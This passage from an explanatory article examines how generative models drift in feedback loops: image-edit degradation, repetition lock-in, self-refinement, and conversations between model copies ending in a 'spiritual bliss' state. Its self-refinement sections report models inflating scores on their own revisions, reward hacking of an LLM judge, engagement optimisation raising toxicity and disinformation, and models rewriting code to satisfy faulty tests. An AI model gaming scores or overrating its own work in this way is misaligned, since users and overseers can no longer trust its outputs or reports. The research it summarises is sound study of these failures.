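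The mask W is 1 where the instruction allows a change and 0 elsewhere, with a soft edge between the two regions. A pixel outside every mask keeps its original value however many steps the loop runs.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,053 edits of photographs with Qwen-Image-Edit. Without a mask, one edit changed the surroundings by roughly a quarter of the full brightness range, and a loop averaging 3.4 edits raised this to about a third. These figures are inflated because the pictures were small. At the editor's preferred resolution, a single edit changed the surroundings by only about 8% of the range. The mask, by design, prevented any change to the surroundings.

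Some drift can still occur inside the mask, so it matters which picture each edit is compared with. For example, a check that rejects any edit changing a face by more than 2% could still let ten edits change it by 20% if it compares each picture with the previous one. Comparing with the original keeps the total change within 2%. Jiang and colleagues use the original. In their simulation, drift without a mask grew with the number of edits when the check used the current picture instead.

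Finding the right mask is the hard part. Automatic masks overlapped poorly with masks drawn by people. Of 90 single edits made through an automatic mask near a face or text, 48% altered the face or text. Checking each result against the original and shrinking the mask after a failure reduced this to 2%, but only 53% of the edits succeeded. Seams were often visible at the edge of the mask. A tight mask also prevents changes that should extend beyond the edited object, such as the light a new lamp casts on the wall behind it.

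Keeping the original image in the editing model's context isn't enough to prevent degradation. When Tang and colleagues used Nano Banana Pro to add objects to a picture within a single chat, the pictures degraded even though the earlier, cleaner versions were still in context. The masks work because a program copies the old pixels, so the model can't redraw them.

### Requests to make it more

In 2023, before the replica loops, people on social media asked image models for a picture of something like a happy dog, then kept asking for a happier one. Know Your Meme quotes a joke that these sequences always end in outer space. They are probably the best-known examples of escalation in image models, but they are poor evidence of a tendency to escalate, because the user asked for more at every step and a model that didn't escalate would be failing at the task. Chen and colleagues include similar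 requests in their benchmark, in 50 four-edit sequences whose later instructions are brief and often adjust the intensity of something. An editing model does well on these if it increases the intensity when told to.

The final images might still reveal something about the model. If a happy dog, a spicy soup and a tidy office all end up among galaxies, the instruction explains why the images escalate but not why they all end up in the same setting. An experimenter could test this by starting from many subjects, asking for "more" of several different qualities, and having people rate the pictures without knowing their order. The same subjects would also need to go through a loop with a neutral instruction, because only escalation in that loop would count as spontaneous.

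By that standard, some caption loops aren't neutral either. One of Conde and colleagues' runs started with a photograph of a child with a frisbee, and by generation 5 the child was gone. People in long cloaks gathered on the beach under a strange sky, and by generation 19 they stood beneath a vast mandala surrounded by planets and galaxies. DALL-E 3 was on its default "vivid" setting, which favours dramatic, hyper-real pictures, so every step included a mild request for drama and the model may not have escalated towards the mystical by itself. Conde and colleagues also ran some loops on the "natural" setting and found that pictures within a run resembled one another less, but they didn't compare how dramatic the pictures became under the two settings.

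### Drift without permission to change anything

Text chains drift when the instruction leaves some freedom, for example to paraphrase or summarise, but image-copying loops drift even when the instruction is to change nothing. A reader commenting on Language Log compares these loops to photocopies of photocopies and points out that text is digital. A model repeating a sentence can choose exactly the same tokens, and a slightly lower probability for the right word usually doesn't change the output, so repetition can be a true fixed point. A model redrawing a whole picture has to get millions of pixels right at once. Their colours can be slightly wrong in any direction, and nothing corrects them before the next copy.

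Researchers can also measure requested and unrequested changes to an image separately, by looking inside and outside the edited region. They can't do this with a paraphrase, because any word may change.

Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, suggests that text loops never became a trend because language has no equivalent of seeing a change at a glance. Seeing the change also helps researchers catch misleading scores. Of 23 standard measures of image quality that Tang and colleagues tried, 21 gave some visibly noisier copies better scores than cleaner ones. One of them, on which lower is better, improved from 34.1 to −9.8 over 20 copies while the picture filled with noise. Nano Banana Pro's summaries of its reasoning first mentioned the noise between copies 20 and 37 on average, depending on the picture, long after it was obvious to people. Anyone looking at the pictures would immediately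 distrust the quality scores, whereas someone checking a text loop would have to read the texts to notice that a score was wrong.

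## A model that reads its own accumulated output

A language model can copy a sentence exactly, so its text avoids the damage that builds up when an image model redraws a picture. Exact copying also lets it repeat one sentence endlessly. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a model was continuing an article about a lunar crater. After one sentence about the crater's age, it repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again. It probably didn't learn this from its training text, Wikipedia articles in which only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

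The model in this example reads the whole history at every step, and nothing in that history marks which words came from a person. Earlier text is usually good evidence about later text. A name that has appeared once will probably appear again, and a line that has appeared three times is probably a refrain or an entry in a log. So a sentence the model sampled by chance becomes evidence about what kind of document it is continuing.

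An urn with one red and one blue ball shows how early chance events can have lasting effects when output accumulates. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected share of red stays at two thirds however many draws follow. Over many draws, each urn settles at its own share of red, anywhere between 0 and 1, although the rule favours neither colour. In a chain of samplers, the effect of the first input fades instead. This difference may explain why the foreign text that Kaplanski inserted had a lasting effect more often when the loop kept its full history.

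### Getting into a repetition and out of it

Language models strengthen a pattern much faster than the urn does. Xu, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 random strings of words. They repeated each one up to 100 times and measured the probability that a 750-million-parameter model gave to the next copy. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they were the first time. The probability then rose almost steadily until it levelled off. Ordinary sentences rose faster than random strings, and sentences that were probable to begin with rose fastest. A model's own sentences are usually probable to begin with, so it gets stuck on them most easily. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating "Answer is A" raises the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

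The effect persists in newer models. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested eleven open models on sentences repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the odds in favour of the next token continuing the repetition were typically about 400 to 1 in the least affected model and 66 million to 1 in the most affected. A loop continues only if the model repeats every token, so the probabilities multiply. At 400 to 1 per token, a 20-token sentence has a 95% chance of being repeated exactly, and the loop would last about 20 more rounds on average, compared with about three million rounds at 66 million to 1.

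As a model repeats itself, it gives the repeated token a growing probability, and the sampling software can then make it impossible to choose any other token. Many systems use a rule called top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 0.9, and discards the rest. If the repeated token alone has a probability of 0.9, it is the only choice left. Chen and Wang found that between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, were locked in this way at the end of the test, while none were locked without the rule.

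In practice the lock matters less than this suggests. When Qwen3-4B wrote structured text such as tables and lists, 59 of 360 attempts ended in an endless loop with its usual settings, and 53 did without top-p at the same temperature of 0.6. Removing top-p leaves a tiny chance of escaping a loop, which is too small to matter much when the text ends after 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, the number of loops fell to 24.

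Most remedies lower the score of tokens that have already appeared. A fixed reduction only delays the loop, because the model's preference for the repeated tokens can outgrow it. Chen and Wang therefore proposed a penalty that grows each time the same continuation returns. With the usual settings, 319 of 1,800 structured texts written by five models looped until they reached the length limit. A popular penalty reduced this to 150, and adding the growing one reduced it to 0. However, both penalties also block repetition that a user asks for, and success on those requests fell from over 90% to about 10%.

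This explains why a loop continues, but not why it begins. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When the models always chose the most probable token, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 30% of its attempts at competition mathematics problems, while the larger model that had produced its training examples looped on 4%. The small model looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

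Their explanation is that restating a known fact is easier to learn than finding the next step. Suppose good reasoning takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates something 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the right step from four others will divide the 70% among the five, giving each 14%. Restating, at 30%, is then the most probable action, so the model takes it every time.

In one case, Pipis and colleagues cut off the small model's text just before its final loop and gave it to the larger model, which continued from the same text without getting stuck.

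Larger models may still escape loops less easily. In tests on the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, Farid found that bigger models needed a higher temperature to escape. The chance of escape falls exponentially with the gap between the scores of the repeated token and the next-highest-scoring token, divided by the temperature. With a gap of 6, the odds against escape at each token are about 400 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and about 160,000 to 1 at 0.5. Farid also tried raising the temperature whenever a loop started. This ended exact loops, but the text was no more coherent than at the best fixed temperature, because the repeated passages were still in the context.

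### Imitation that overshoots

When a model repeats a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, but the content doesn't become more extreme. Content escalates only if the model writes something more extreme than the text it imitates. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models received examples of a real user's tweets and wrote replies as that user. Nearly all the models tended to write replies that were more toxic than the user's median tweet. The experiment didn't feed the replies back to the models, so it doesn't show whether the toxicity would keep increasing.

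A long history would slow such a gain. If each text is 5% more intense than the last one, the hundredth is about 130 times as intense as the start. If each is instead 5% more intense than the average of all earlier texts, the hundredth is only about 29% above the start, because the early texts hold the average down. Real models presumably fall in between, depending on how much weight recent text has. Keeping the history can therefore make escalation milder, although it can also make repetition worse.

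### Feedback before any word is chosen

Some models are fed their own unfinished output. A diffusion language model generates a whole passage by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, much as image generators do. In a technique called self-conditioning, each step also receives the model's previous guess at the clean passage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, found that a family of such models called ELF repeated itself far more than news articles do. Strengthening the feedback increased the repetition, and a model trained without self-conditioning produced almost none.

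They explain this by saying that the guesses converge to a fixed point. Guesses can differ from the fixed point in many directions, and the differences shrink at different speeds. If one shrinks by 10% per step and another by 50%, then after ten steps 35% of the first remains but only 0.1% of the second. The remaining difference is almost entirely in the direction where it shrinks most slowly. In ELF, text tended to be more repetitive when guesses were further along that direction.

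To test this, Zhang and colleagues estimated a repetition direction by comparing runs with much and little repetition, then subtracted it from the feedback at every step. In the smallest model, the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text fell from 7.28% to 4.48%. The feedback clearly contributes to repetition, since changing its strength changed the result. The evidence that a single direction causes the repetition is weaker, because more than half of the repetition remained, though they had chosen a moderate correction to protect the quality of the text. A common automatic measure of text quality would have hidden the problem, since repetitive passages scored better on it.

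The loop in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* also feeds back no finished text, only an average of all possible tokens, weighted by probability. Each new average replaces the last, so no history builds up. Periodic and chaotic loops occurred in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and an artificial push towards philosophical content could switch a loop from one to the other. One periodic loop alternated between "is" and "it". In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly. Changing how the computer grouped the calculations, which affects only rounding, altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones.

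Ordinary generation works differently, because the context grows and the model chooses one token at a time. But Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) report in *Chaos in reason* that runs from slightly different prompts also diverge, in sudden jumps, as a model writes out its reasoning. A possible explanation is that a small difference has no effect on the text until it changes one token, after which the model is continuing a different text in each run. Two such runs may therefore produce different results even without random sampling.

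### Judging its own revisions

In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, then repeatedly criticises and revises it. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ran ten rounds of this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models. In one task, the models translated sentences from Yoruba and three other languages into English and scored each translation from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. In each round, the model received only the last draft and its feedback.

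One Yoruba sentence describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation −11. After two revisions, the translation still described rats developing diabetes. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4's own score had risen to 0.

A graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after the ten rounds. The table shows how many points too high the models' own marks were on average.

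| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

The human marks did not measurably improve. The English did become more fluent by an automatic measure, which might help explain why the models rated it favourably.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues describe this as a model's growing bias towards its own output, but the rule for keeping revisions would have a similar effect on any judge that makes mistakes. Suppose an unbiased judge marks eleven equally good drafts, each with a random error of typically one point. The highest mark will be about 1.6 points too high on average. Another of their experiments supports this reading. LLaMA2-7B overrated a translation by 8.75 points when it produced only one, and by 20.9 points when it picked the best of 32 by its own marks, without any revision.

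There is also some evidence that models really do favour their own output. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations, they scored the paraphrases more generously, relative to their true quality, than the originals, even though the paraphrases had not been selected for high scores. The paraphrases were mostly worse than the originals, but the models' scores did not reflect this.

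Better feedback solved much of the problem. An outside program with access to a correct translation gave the models the location, type and severity of their errors, but not the corrections. Translations then improved over five rounds, and GPT-4 corrected its mention of diabetic rats to four-month-old mice. Because the feedback was based on a correct translation, this result shows the value of accurate information, not of a second opinion as such. Model size also helped. The largest LLaMA2 model's bias stopped growing after five rounds, while that of the two smaller ones continued to grow.

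These models are now old, and later findings on self-preference in single judgements are mixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found it in reasoning models as well. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. This is bad for self-refinement, because wrong answers are the ones that need revising. But *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign of it when models decided whether to accept a correction. Four mid-sized models rejected 15.3% of good corrections to their own drafts, and other models rejected 20.4% of the same corrections. With 85 drafts, the study was too small to rule out a difference of less than about 13 percentage points. The corrections also fixed simple faults, such as a missing keyword, where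 taste matters little.

According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost every new refinement system it covers bases its criticism on something outside the model, such as the result of running code or a source it has looked up.

### Revising to raise a score

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one instance of a model revise college application essays while another instance of the same model scored them from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The loop started with 23 human-written essays and ran for five revisions. Human reviewers with a background in the humanities scored every version by the same criteria, without knowing its history.

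GPT-3.5's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell at the last revision. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the model's marks were again too high, but the human marks rose in the later rounds too.

The conversation shared by the author and judge must have contributed to the inflated marks. When Pan and colleagues gave the essays to a fresh instance of GPT-3.5 with no access to that conversation, its marks stayed close to the human ones. They suggest that author and judge have the same blind spots, so the revisions drift towards essays that both overrate. This is doubtful, because the fresh instance had those blind spots too and didn't inflate its marks. Perhaps the judge gave higher marks because the conversation showed the author following its earlier advice.

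The gap was also larger when both instances saw three earlier rounds than when both saw one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That is odd, since a judge that sees three rounds should be influenced by them however many the author sees. With 23 essays per condition, the difference may be noise.

In the essay loop, the only measured escalation was in the marks. The clearest case of escalating text comes from another 2024 experiment, by a different group whose first author is also called Pan. According to that group's summary, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, and they also became more toxic. The humans in the experiment were simulated. Toxicity wasn't the goal, whereas users in the image loops kept asking for a happier dog.

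A side effect like this can occur even when the score and the harmful quality are only modestly correlated. Keeping the most engaging of four variations raises engagement by about one standard deviation per step. If the correlation between engagement and toxicity is 0.3, toxicity rises by about 0.3 standard deviations per step. Each increase is too small to look alarming, but the total reaches about three standard deviations after ten steps, unless the model tends to return to less toxic output.

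A score can also be used to change a model's weights. In El and Zou (2025), *Moloch's Bargain*, two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for 20 simulated readers. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages the readers preferred. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the trained models produced more harmful content of the kind measured, such as false claims about a product. The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. The study used only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the harm would keep growing with more.

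Choosing among finished outputs can have a similar effect without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when outputs are chosen by an imperfect score, choosing from a larger set typically raises the true quality of the chosen output at first and then lowers it. An imperfect score isn't always harmful, because the damage depends on which outputs it overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge who adds the same bonus to every output still ranks them correctly.

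Wahi also describes a system that looked for defects and explained its findings. Revising its prompt made it adopt the vocabulary that an automatic judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

Feedback from outside the model prevents a loop from drifting only if the feedback is correct, and incorrect feedback can make the output worse. In *COBALT* (2026), models received incorrect test results for their programs, and even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests.

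### Telling the three mechanisms apart

Self-imitation, self-approval and the pursuit of a score can all make a loop drift in one direction, but removing part of the loop should affect each of them differently.

| Mechanism | Delete the history | Replace the judge | Remove the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-imitation | Drift stops or weakens | No change | No change |
| Self-approval | Little change | Inflated marks disappear | The model's approval no longer affects the text |
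| Pursuit of a score | Drift continues if the latest draft and score remain | Drift turns towards what the new judge prefers | Drift stops |

By this reasoning, the translation loops are a case of self-approval, since the marks became inflated even though no round included the full history. The essay loops look more like a mixture, because the model had a score to raise, but a judge without the history gave much lower marks. The most useful comparison for the tweets would be the same number of revisions with a neutral instruction. If toxicity then fell, as it did in the chains of Perez and colleagues, the pursuit of engagement would be the likely cause of the original rise.

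The mechanisms can also reinforce each other. A loop with an engagement score might produce an angry post in the third round, and later posts might imitate its tone because it stays in the context. Removing the score in the tenth round would remove the incentive but not the angry post. If the anger continued, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the score had never mattered. Comparing the results with a separate run that never had a score would avoid this mistake.

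### Measuring what the model would write anyway

These tests can't show whether a loop has passed the model's usual level or only returned to it, because that requires an estimate of the model's prior. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the theorem about samplers to try to estimate GPT-4's prior. They ran 100 chains in which GPT-4 made predictions from data, with each prediction determining the data for the next. If GPT-4 behaves like a Bayesian sampler, the predictions late in the chains should follow its prior.

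For example, a model might be given the result of ten coin tosses, 7 of them heads, and estimate the coin's chance of heads. A program then simulates ten tosses using that estimate and gives the model the new result. At each step the model receives only the latest result, so it has no history to imitate.

The method's results depend heavily on how the model picks its answer. Suppose the model has a flat prior, meaning it considers every chance of heads equally likely in advance. If it samples from its posterior, the late answers will spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and so reveal the flat prior. If it always gives the average of its posterior, they will cluster around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If it always gives the most probable value, which here is just the observed share of heads, every chain will eventually get ten heads or none and stay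 at 1 or 0, making the flat prior look like a strong belief in extremes.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether a model chooses randomly or deterministically in the same kind of task. A simple check is to give the model the same result many times. After 7 heads in 10 flips, a sampler with a flat prior should give answers with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. If the model answers 0.7 every time, its chains won't reveal its prior.

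## Two models in conversation

In most of the loops so far, the model got an instruction at every step. When two copies of a chatbot talk freely, they get one vague instruction at the start and then only each other's replies. The drift therefore shows more of the model's own tendencies, although the opening instruction and the obligation to keep replying can still shape it.

### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

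Anthropic had pairs of Claude Opus 4 copies talk to each other as part of a welfare assessment, which looked for signs that the model might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The opening prompts included little more than "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Most then followed the course described in the introduction, moving from profuse thanks to spiritual talk of cosmic unity. Near the end of one conversation, one copy wrote only "[Silence]" and the other answered "[Perfect stillness]".

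Anthropic's figure of 90–100% is only for conversations that turned to consciousness. For the spiritual stage, its system card gives no percentage, only the word "most". People often apply the figure to the spiritual stage by mistake. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, for example, puts the share of conversations that reach the bliss state at about 100%.

In Anthropic's 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, about three times per turn. The averages for emoji are less informative. The spiral emoji averaged 15 per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725, about nine tenths of the total. The models in that conversation were presumably imitating their own earlier output, which is also what makes a model repeat a sentence endlessly.

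An empty prompt makes the bliss state more likely but isn't necessary. In automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations still reached the state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. Claude started with plans for darknet nodes and laundering cryptocurrency, moved on to the "profound beauty" of understanding the system, and ended with single characters for "one" and "emptiness". In another test in the same system card, the auditor was a Claude model. If that was also true in these conversations, two similar models were still answering each other, and the 13% figure is weaker evidence about conversations with people.

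Claude may steer towards these conversations because it enjoys them. When Anthropic gave the model the transcripts and asked for an interpretation, its answers expressed wonder and described the conversations as joyous, if it has experiences at all. But copies that could leave at any time usually did so before the spiritual stage, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for reaching it.

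### The same test on later Claude models

For the Claude Mythos Preview card (2026), Anthropic repeated the test on several generations of Claude, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The opening instructions were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in the bliss state 32% of the time, with long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, but no conversations between models from the 4.5 generation onwards did. A model with a true rate of 1.5% would have only about a 5% chance of producing no cases in 200 conversations, so the rate in these later models is probably lower.

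The 32% isn't directly comparable with the "most" reported for Opus 4, because it comes from a different model and the newer analysis treats exchanges of blank space as a separate ending.

The later models still ran out of things to discuss. Conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6 shrank to exchanges of single emoji 66% of the time, and those between copies of Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations remained coherent but kept returning to why the conversation couldn't end. In one, the copies compared how certain they were about their own experiences, wrote a sonnet about it, and said goodbye. Each then promised to let the other have the last word, but they kept saying goodbye. Anthropic notes that conversations sometimes opened with a small shared task, but this structure faded within a few turns.

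The topics also changed. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% with Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Some of this drop comes from how the conversations were labeled. Half of the Mythos Preview conversations were labeled as being about uncertainty, meaning the model's uncertainty about its own experience. In a typical one, the first copy opened by asking the other what its experience was like right now, which is close to what Opus 4 asked in conversations labeled as being about consciousness. The change in emoji use is clearer. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2, and Mythos Preview averaged 37.

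Every model went through the same kind of loop, so these differences must come mostly from training. The comparison doesn't show which change in training removed the bliss state.

The endless goodbyes may be due more to the format, since the program connecting the copies requires a reply to every message, and the polite reply to a goodbye is another goodbye. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a blog post about similar runs, describes copies that agree to stop but continue for dozens of exchanges. Two copies of Opus 4.6 guessed that they were both AIs, addressed the person who had set up the conversation, and in one case ended up repeating "hi".

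Anthropic's more recent cards don't seem to continue the series. The contents pages of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 list no test of this kind. The bliss state still appears in the newer Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models mentioned in the introduction.

### A survey of many models

A survey posted online in February 2026 tested models from many companies. Each model talked to a copy of itself for 30 turns after one of five opening prompts, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" Both copies had a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation, which said only "You are a helpful assistant".

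The endings differed by model but were roughly consistent across the five prompts. GPT-5.2 turned to designing systems and protocols. Grok 4.1 Fast produced word salad, including "HYPERBIGBANG, GOD-BRO!" Some conversations ended in imitation shutdown messages such as "[System Halted]", and others ended in blank space or talk of stillness.

Giving the models a topic delayed this but didn't prevent it. When GPT-5.2 had to talk about climbing, the conversation began normally, became strange, and then got stuck in a loop. The survey's author also wrote a system prompt that forbade the model's usual behaviour. That conversation also began normally, but by turn 22 GPT-5.2 had produced a full branching decision system. With both the topic and the prohibition, three runs stayed on climbing but became very technical, analysing how one failure leads to the next. A climber who read the climbing conversations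 said the models sounded like people who had read a lot about the sport but never done it.

Pairing different models gave stranger results. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a colour called "synchroil", representing mutual recognition between AIs, and wrote a five-clause covenant to honour it. After a few more turns of ritual, Claude pointed out that they were probably stuck in a loop. Grok carried on, but the conversation eventually faded into silence.

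In another test, one of the two copies had to play a human user. Grok's conversations then covered fantasy football, video games, beer recipes and a synthwave playlist. Claude left the conversation in new ways, such as closing the browser tab.

The author also tested OLMo, an open model whose developers publish copies saved at different stages of training. Its post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Early in this stage, the copies repeated bullet points about safety policy, followed by chains of postscripts. By step 6,000, every conversation was stuck in an exact two-turn cycle. The conversations became more varied in the next stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They were richest early in the last stage, reinforcement learning, with discussions of gene editing and the light organs of the vampire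 squid. By step 2,300 of that stage, four of the five conversations were what the author called "pure zen". The finished OLMo models' conversations had no single typical ending, though they often got stuck in goodbyes.

One reader objected that the opening prompts sounded like something a hippie would say, which might encourage spiritual answers. The same objection applies to Anthropic's test of Opus 4, which used almost the same words. The climbing runs are a partial answer for GPT-5.2, but they don't show what Claude would do after a dry, clinical prompt. Another reader suspected that the runs with Claude Opus 4.5 had used a different system prompt from the reported one, because the copies knew at once that they were both AIs.

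The number of runs was also small. Even if all five of a model's conversations end the same way, the true rate of that ending could be as low as 55%, since at that rate all five would end that way about 5% of the time. In one run, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it had been a human facilitator all along. A reader doubted that this was an attractor, and the author had seen it only once.

In about 30 conversations that readers ran between copies of GPT-4o, the copies mostly ended up repeating bullet points about some technology. Another reader gave a mystical persona to only one of the two copies. The other copy soon replied in the same style, with lines such as "Stillness is now the architecture." So GPT-4o seems to have at least two attractors, and a partner with an unusual persona can be enough to move it from one to the other.

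### Debates between different models

The survey's mixed pairs don't show how much each model influences the other. Ko and Geiping tried to measure this in the debates mentioned in the introduction. The 20 topics ranged from the death penalty to Pokémon Go, and one model received a reason to support a position while the other received a reason to oppose it. Claude Opus debated only itself, for 10 turns instead of 20, because of the cost. Ko and Geiping represented each reply as a list of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for the topic, so that a debate about zoos could resemble one about taxes if the models argued in a similar way.

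To measure how far apart the models ended when each debated itself, Ko and Geiping compared each model's final replies with those of the nearest other model. The score is the average squared distance between the two sets, divided by the model's own spread, which is the average squared distance of its final replies from their centre. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

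But this score can never be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the spread of the one, plus the spread of the other, plus the squared distance between their centres. Dividing by the model's own spread gives

score = 1 + (other model's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread.

Two models that ended in exactly the same region would therefore score 2. Gemini Flash scores 4.08 mostly because the endings of its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini, are twice as spread out as its own. If the two models' endings had the same centre, Gemini Flash would still score 2.99.

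We can test this better by calculating the distances between the centres from the published figures. The squared distance between Nemotron and its nearest neighbour, Gemini Flash, is about 0.115. Two sets of 20 debates with no real difference between them would typically give about 0.022, so the models probably end in different places. But the difference is modest, because the two centres are about 0.34 apart, while a typical Nemotron debate ends about 0.61 from Nemotron's own centre.

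It is also doubtful that all of these regions are attractors. If they were, debates on different topics should become more alike. They did for Gemini Flash, whose spread across topics fell by 40% between the first and last turns, and for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5. The spread grew for the other five models.

When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart.

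Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved toward its partner when two different models debated. On their scale, 0 is where a model ends up after debating itself, and 1 is where its partner ends up after debating itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.665 on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.266. Claude Haiku moved less than each of its partners, though only slightly less than Qwen 3.5.

Chance probably inflates these figures. Suppose a model's debate with itself about zoos happened to end unusually far from its partner's. Its next debate about zoos would probably end closer to the partner's, even if the partner had no influence. If chance explained the whole distance between two equally variable models, both would appear to move halfway. Running each model's debates with itself twice would show how large this effect is. The average of 23.6% doesn't have this problem, so it is safer evidence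 that models influence each other.

In mixed debates, the final replies moved towards a compromise, but they also moved off the line between the two models, by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of its length. On average, no model moved that far towards its partner. Some of this sideways movement must be ordinary variation between runs, because random differences in a space with 384 dimensions lie almost entirely off any given line.

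The most convincing evidence that one model influences another is the habit of commenting on the conversation itself. A language model rated each reply for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. In debates with itself, Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for this habit, compared with 0.116 for the next-highest model, Qwen 3.5. Other models made more of these comments when they debated Claude Haiku. Anthropic had found the same habit outside debates, in free conversations between copies of Haiku 4.5, half of which were mainly about the conversation itself. Flattery also spread, mostly from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5.

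The models' opinions didn't become more and more extreme. After each turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about the topic on a scale from 1 to 5. When no sides were assigned, each model settled at its own level. In mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral from either side, and GPT models assigned to oppose a position sometimes came to support it. Grok kept its strong support throughout.

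### Why the conversations converge

Scott Alexander's essay explains the Claude conversations as mutual amplification. In Ko and Geiping's summary, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies, and the increases compound over the turns. This is the case in the theory section where both speakers have a gain above 1. The explanation fits the rise from politeness to profuse thanks, and the spread of flattery shows that one model can pass a warm tone to another. It also fits the disappearance of the bliss state in later Claude models, since models trained to have a different character would amplify different tendencies.

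Amplification doesn't explain the last stage well, though, because the messages dwindle to silence, blank space and single emoji instead of intensifying. The theory also doesn't apply to every quality, since the opinions in Ko and Geiping's debates settled. A direct test would be to start two copies from the ecstatic part of an old transcript and see whether they became calmer or more ecstatic.

Another explanation is that the assistant is a fictional character with too little detail. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that post-training never fully defines this character, so a model has to fill the gaps with patterns from its training texts. On this view, the character gives a model little guidance when two assistants talk with no user and no task. The role-play test supports this, since Grok chatted about beer and football once one copy had a definite part to play. So do the conversations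 with GPT-4o, in which a persona made the difference between bullet points and mysticism. But a vaguely defined character is compatible with almost any ending, so this doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4 turned to cosmic unity and GPT-5.2 to protocols.

The survey's author suggested that long conversations between copies of a model are so unlike the training dialogues that the model falls back on habits from pretraining, such as repeating patterns. The tests on OLMo give this limited support. Copies from early in post-training, which should be closest to a pretrained model, repeated themselves most mechanically. If finished models returned to the same state, their conversations should end the same way, but the later copies of OLMo drifted into zen and goodbyes, and GPT-5.2 built elaborate systems. A return to pretraining could still explain exact loops and perhaps Grok's word salad.

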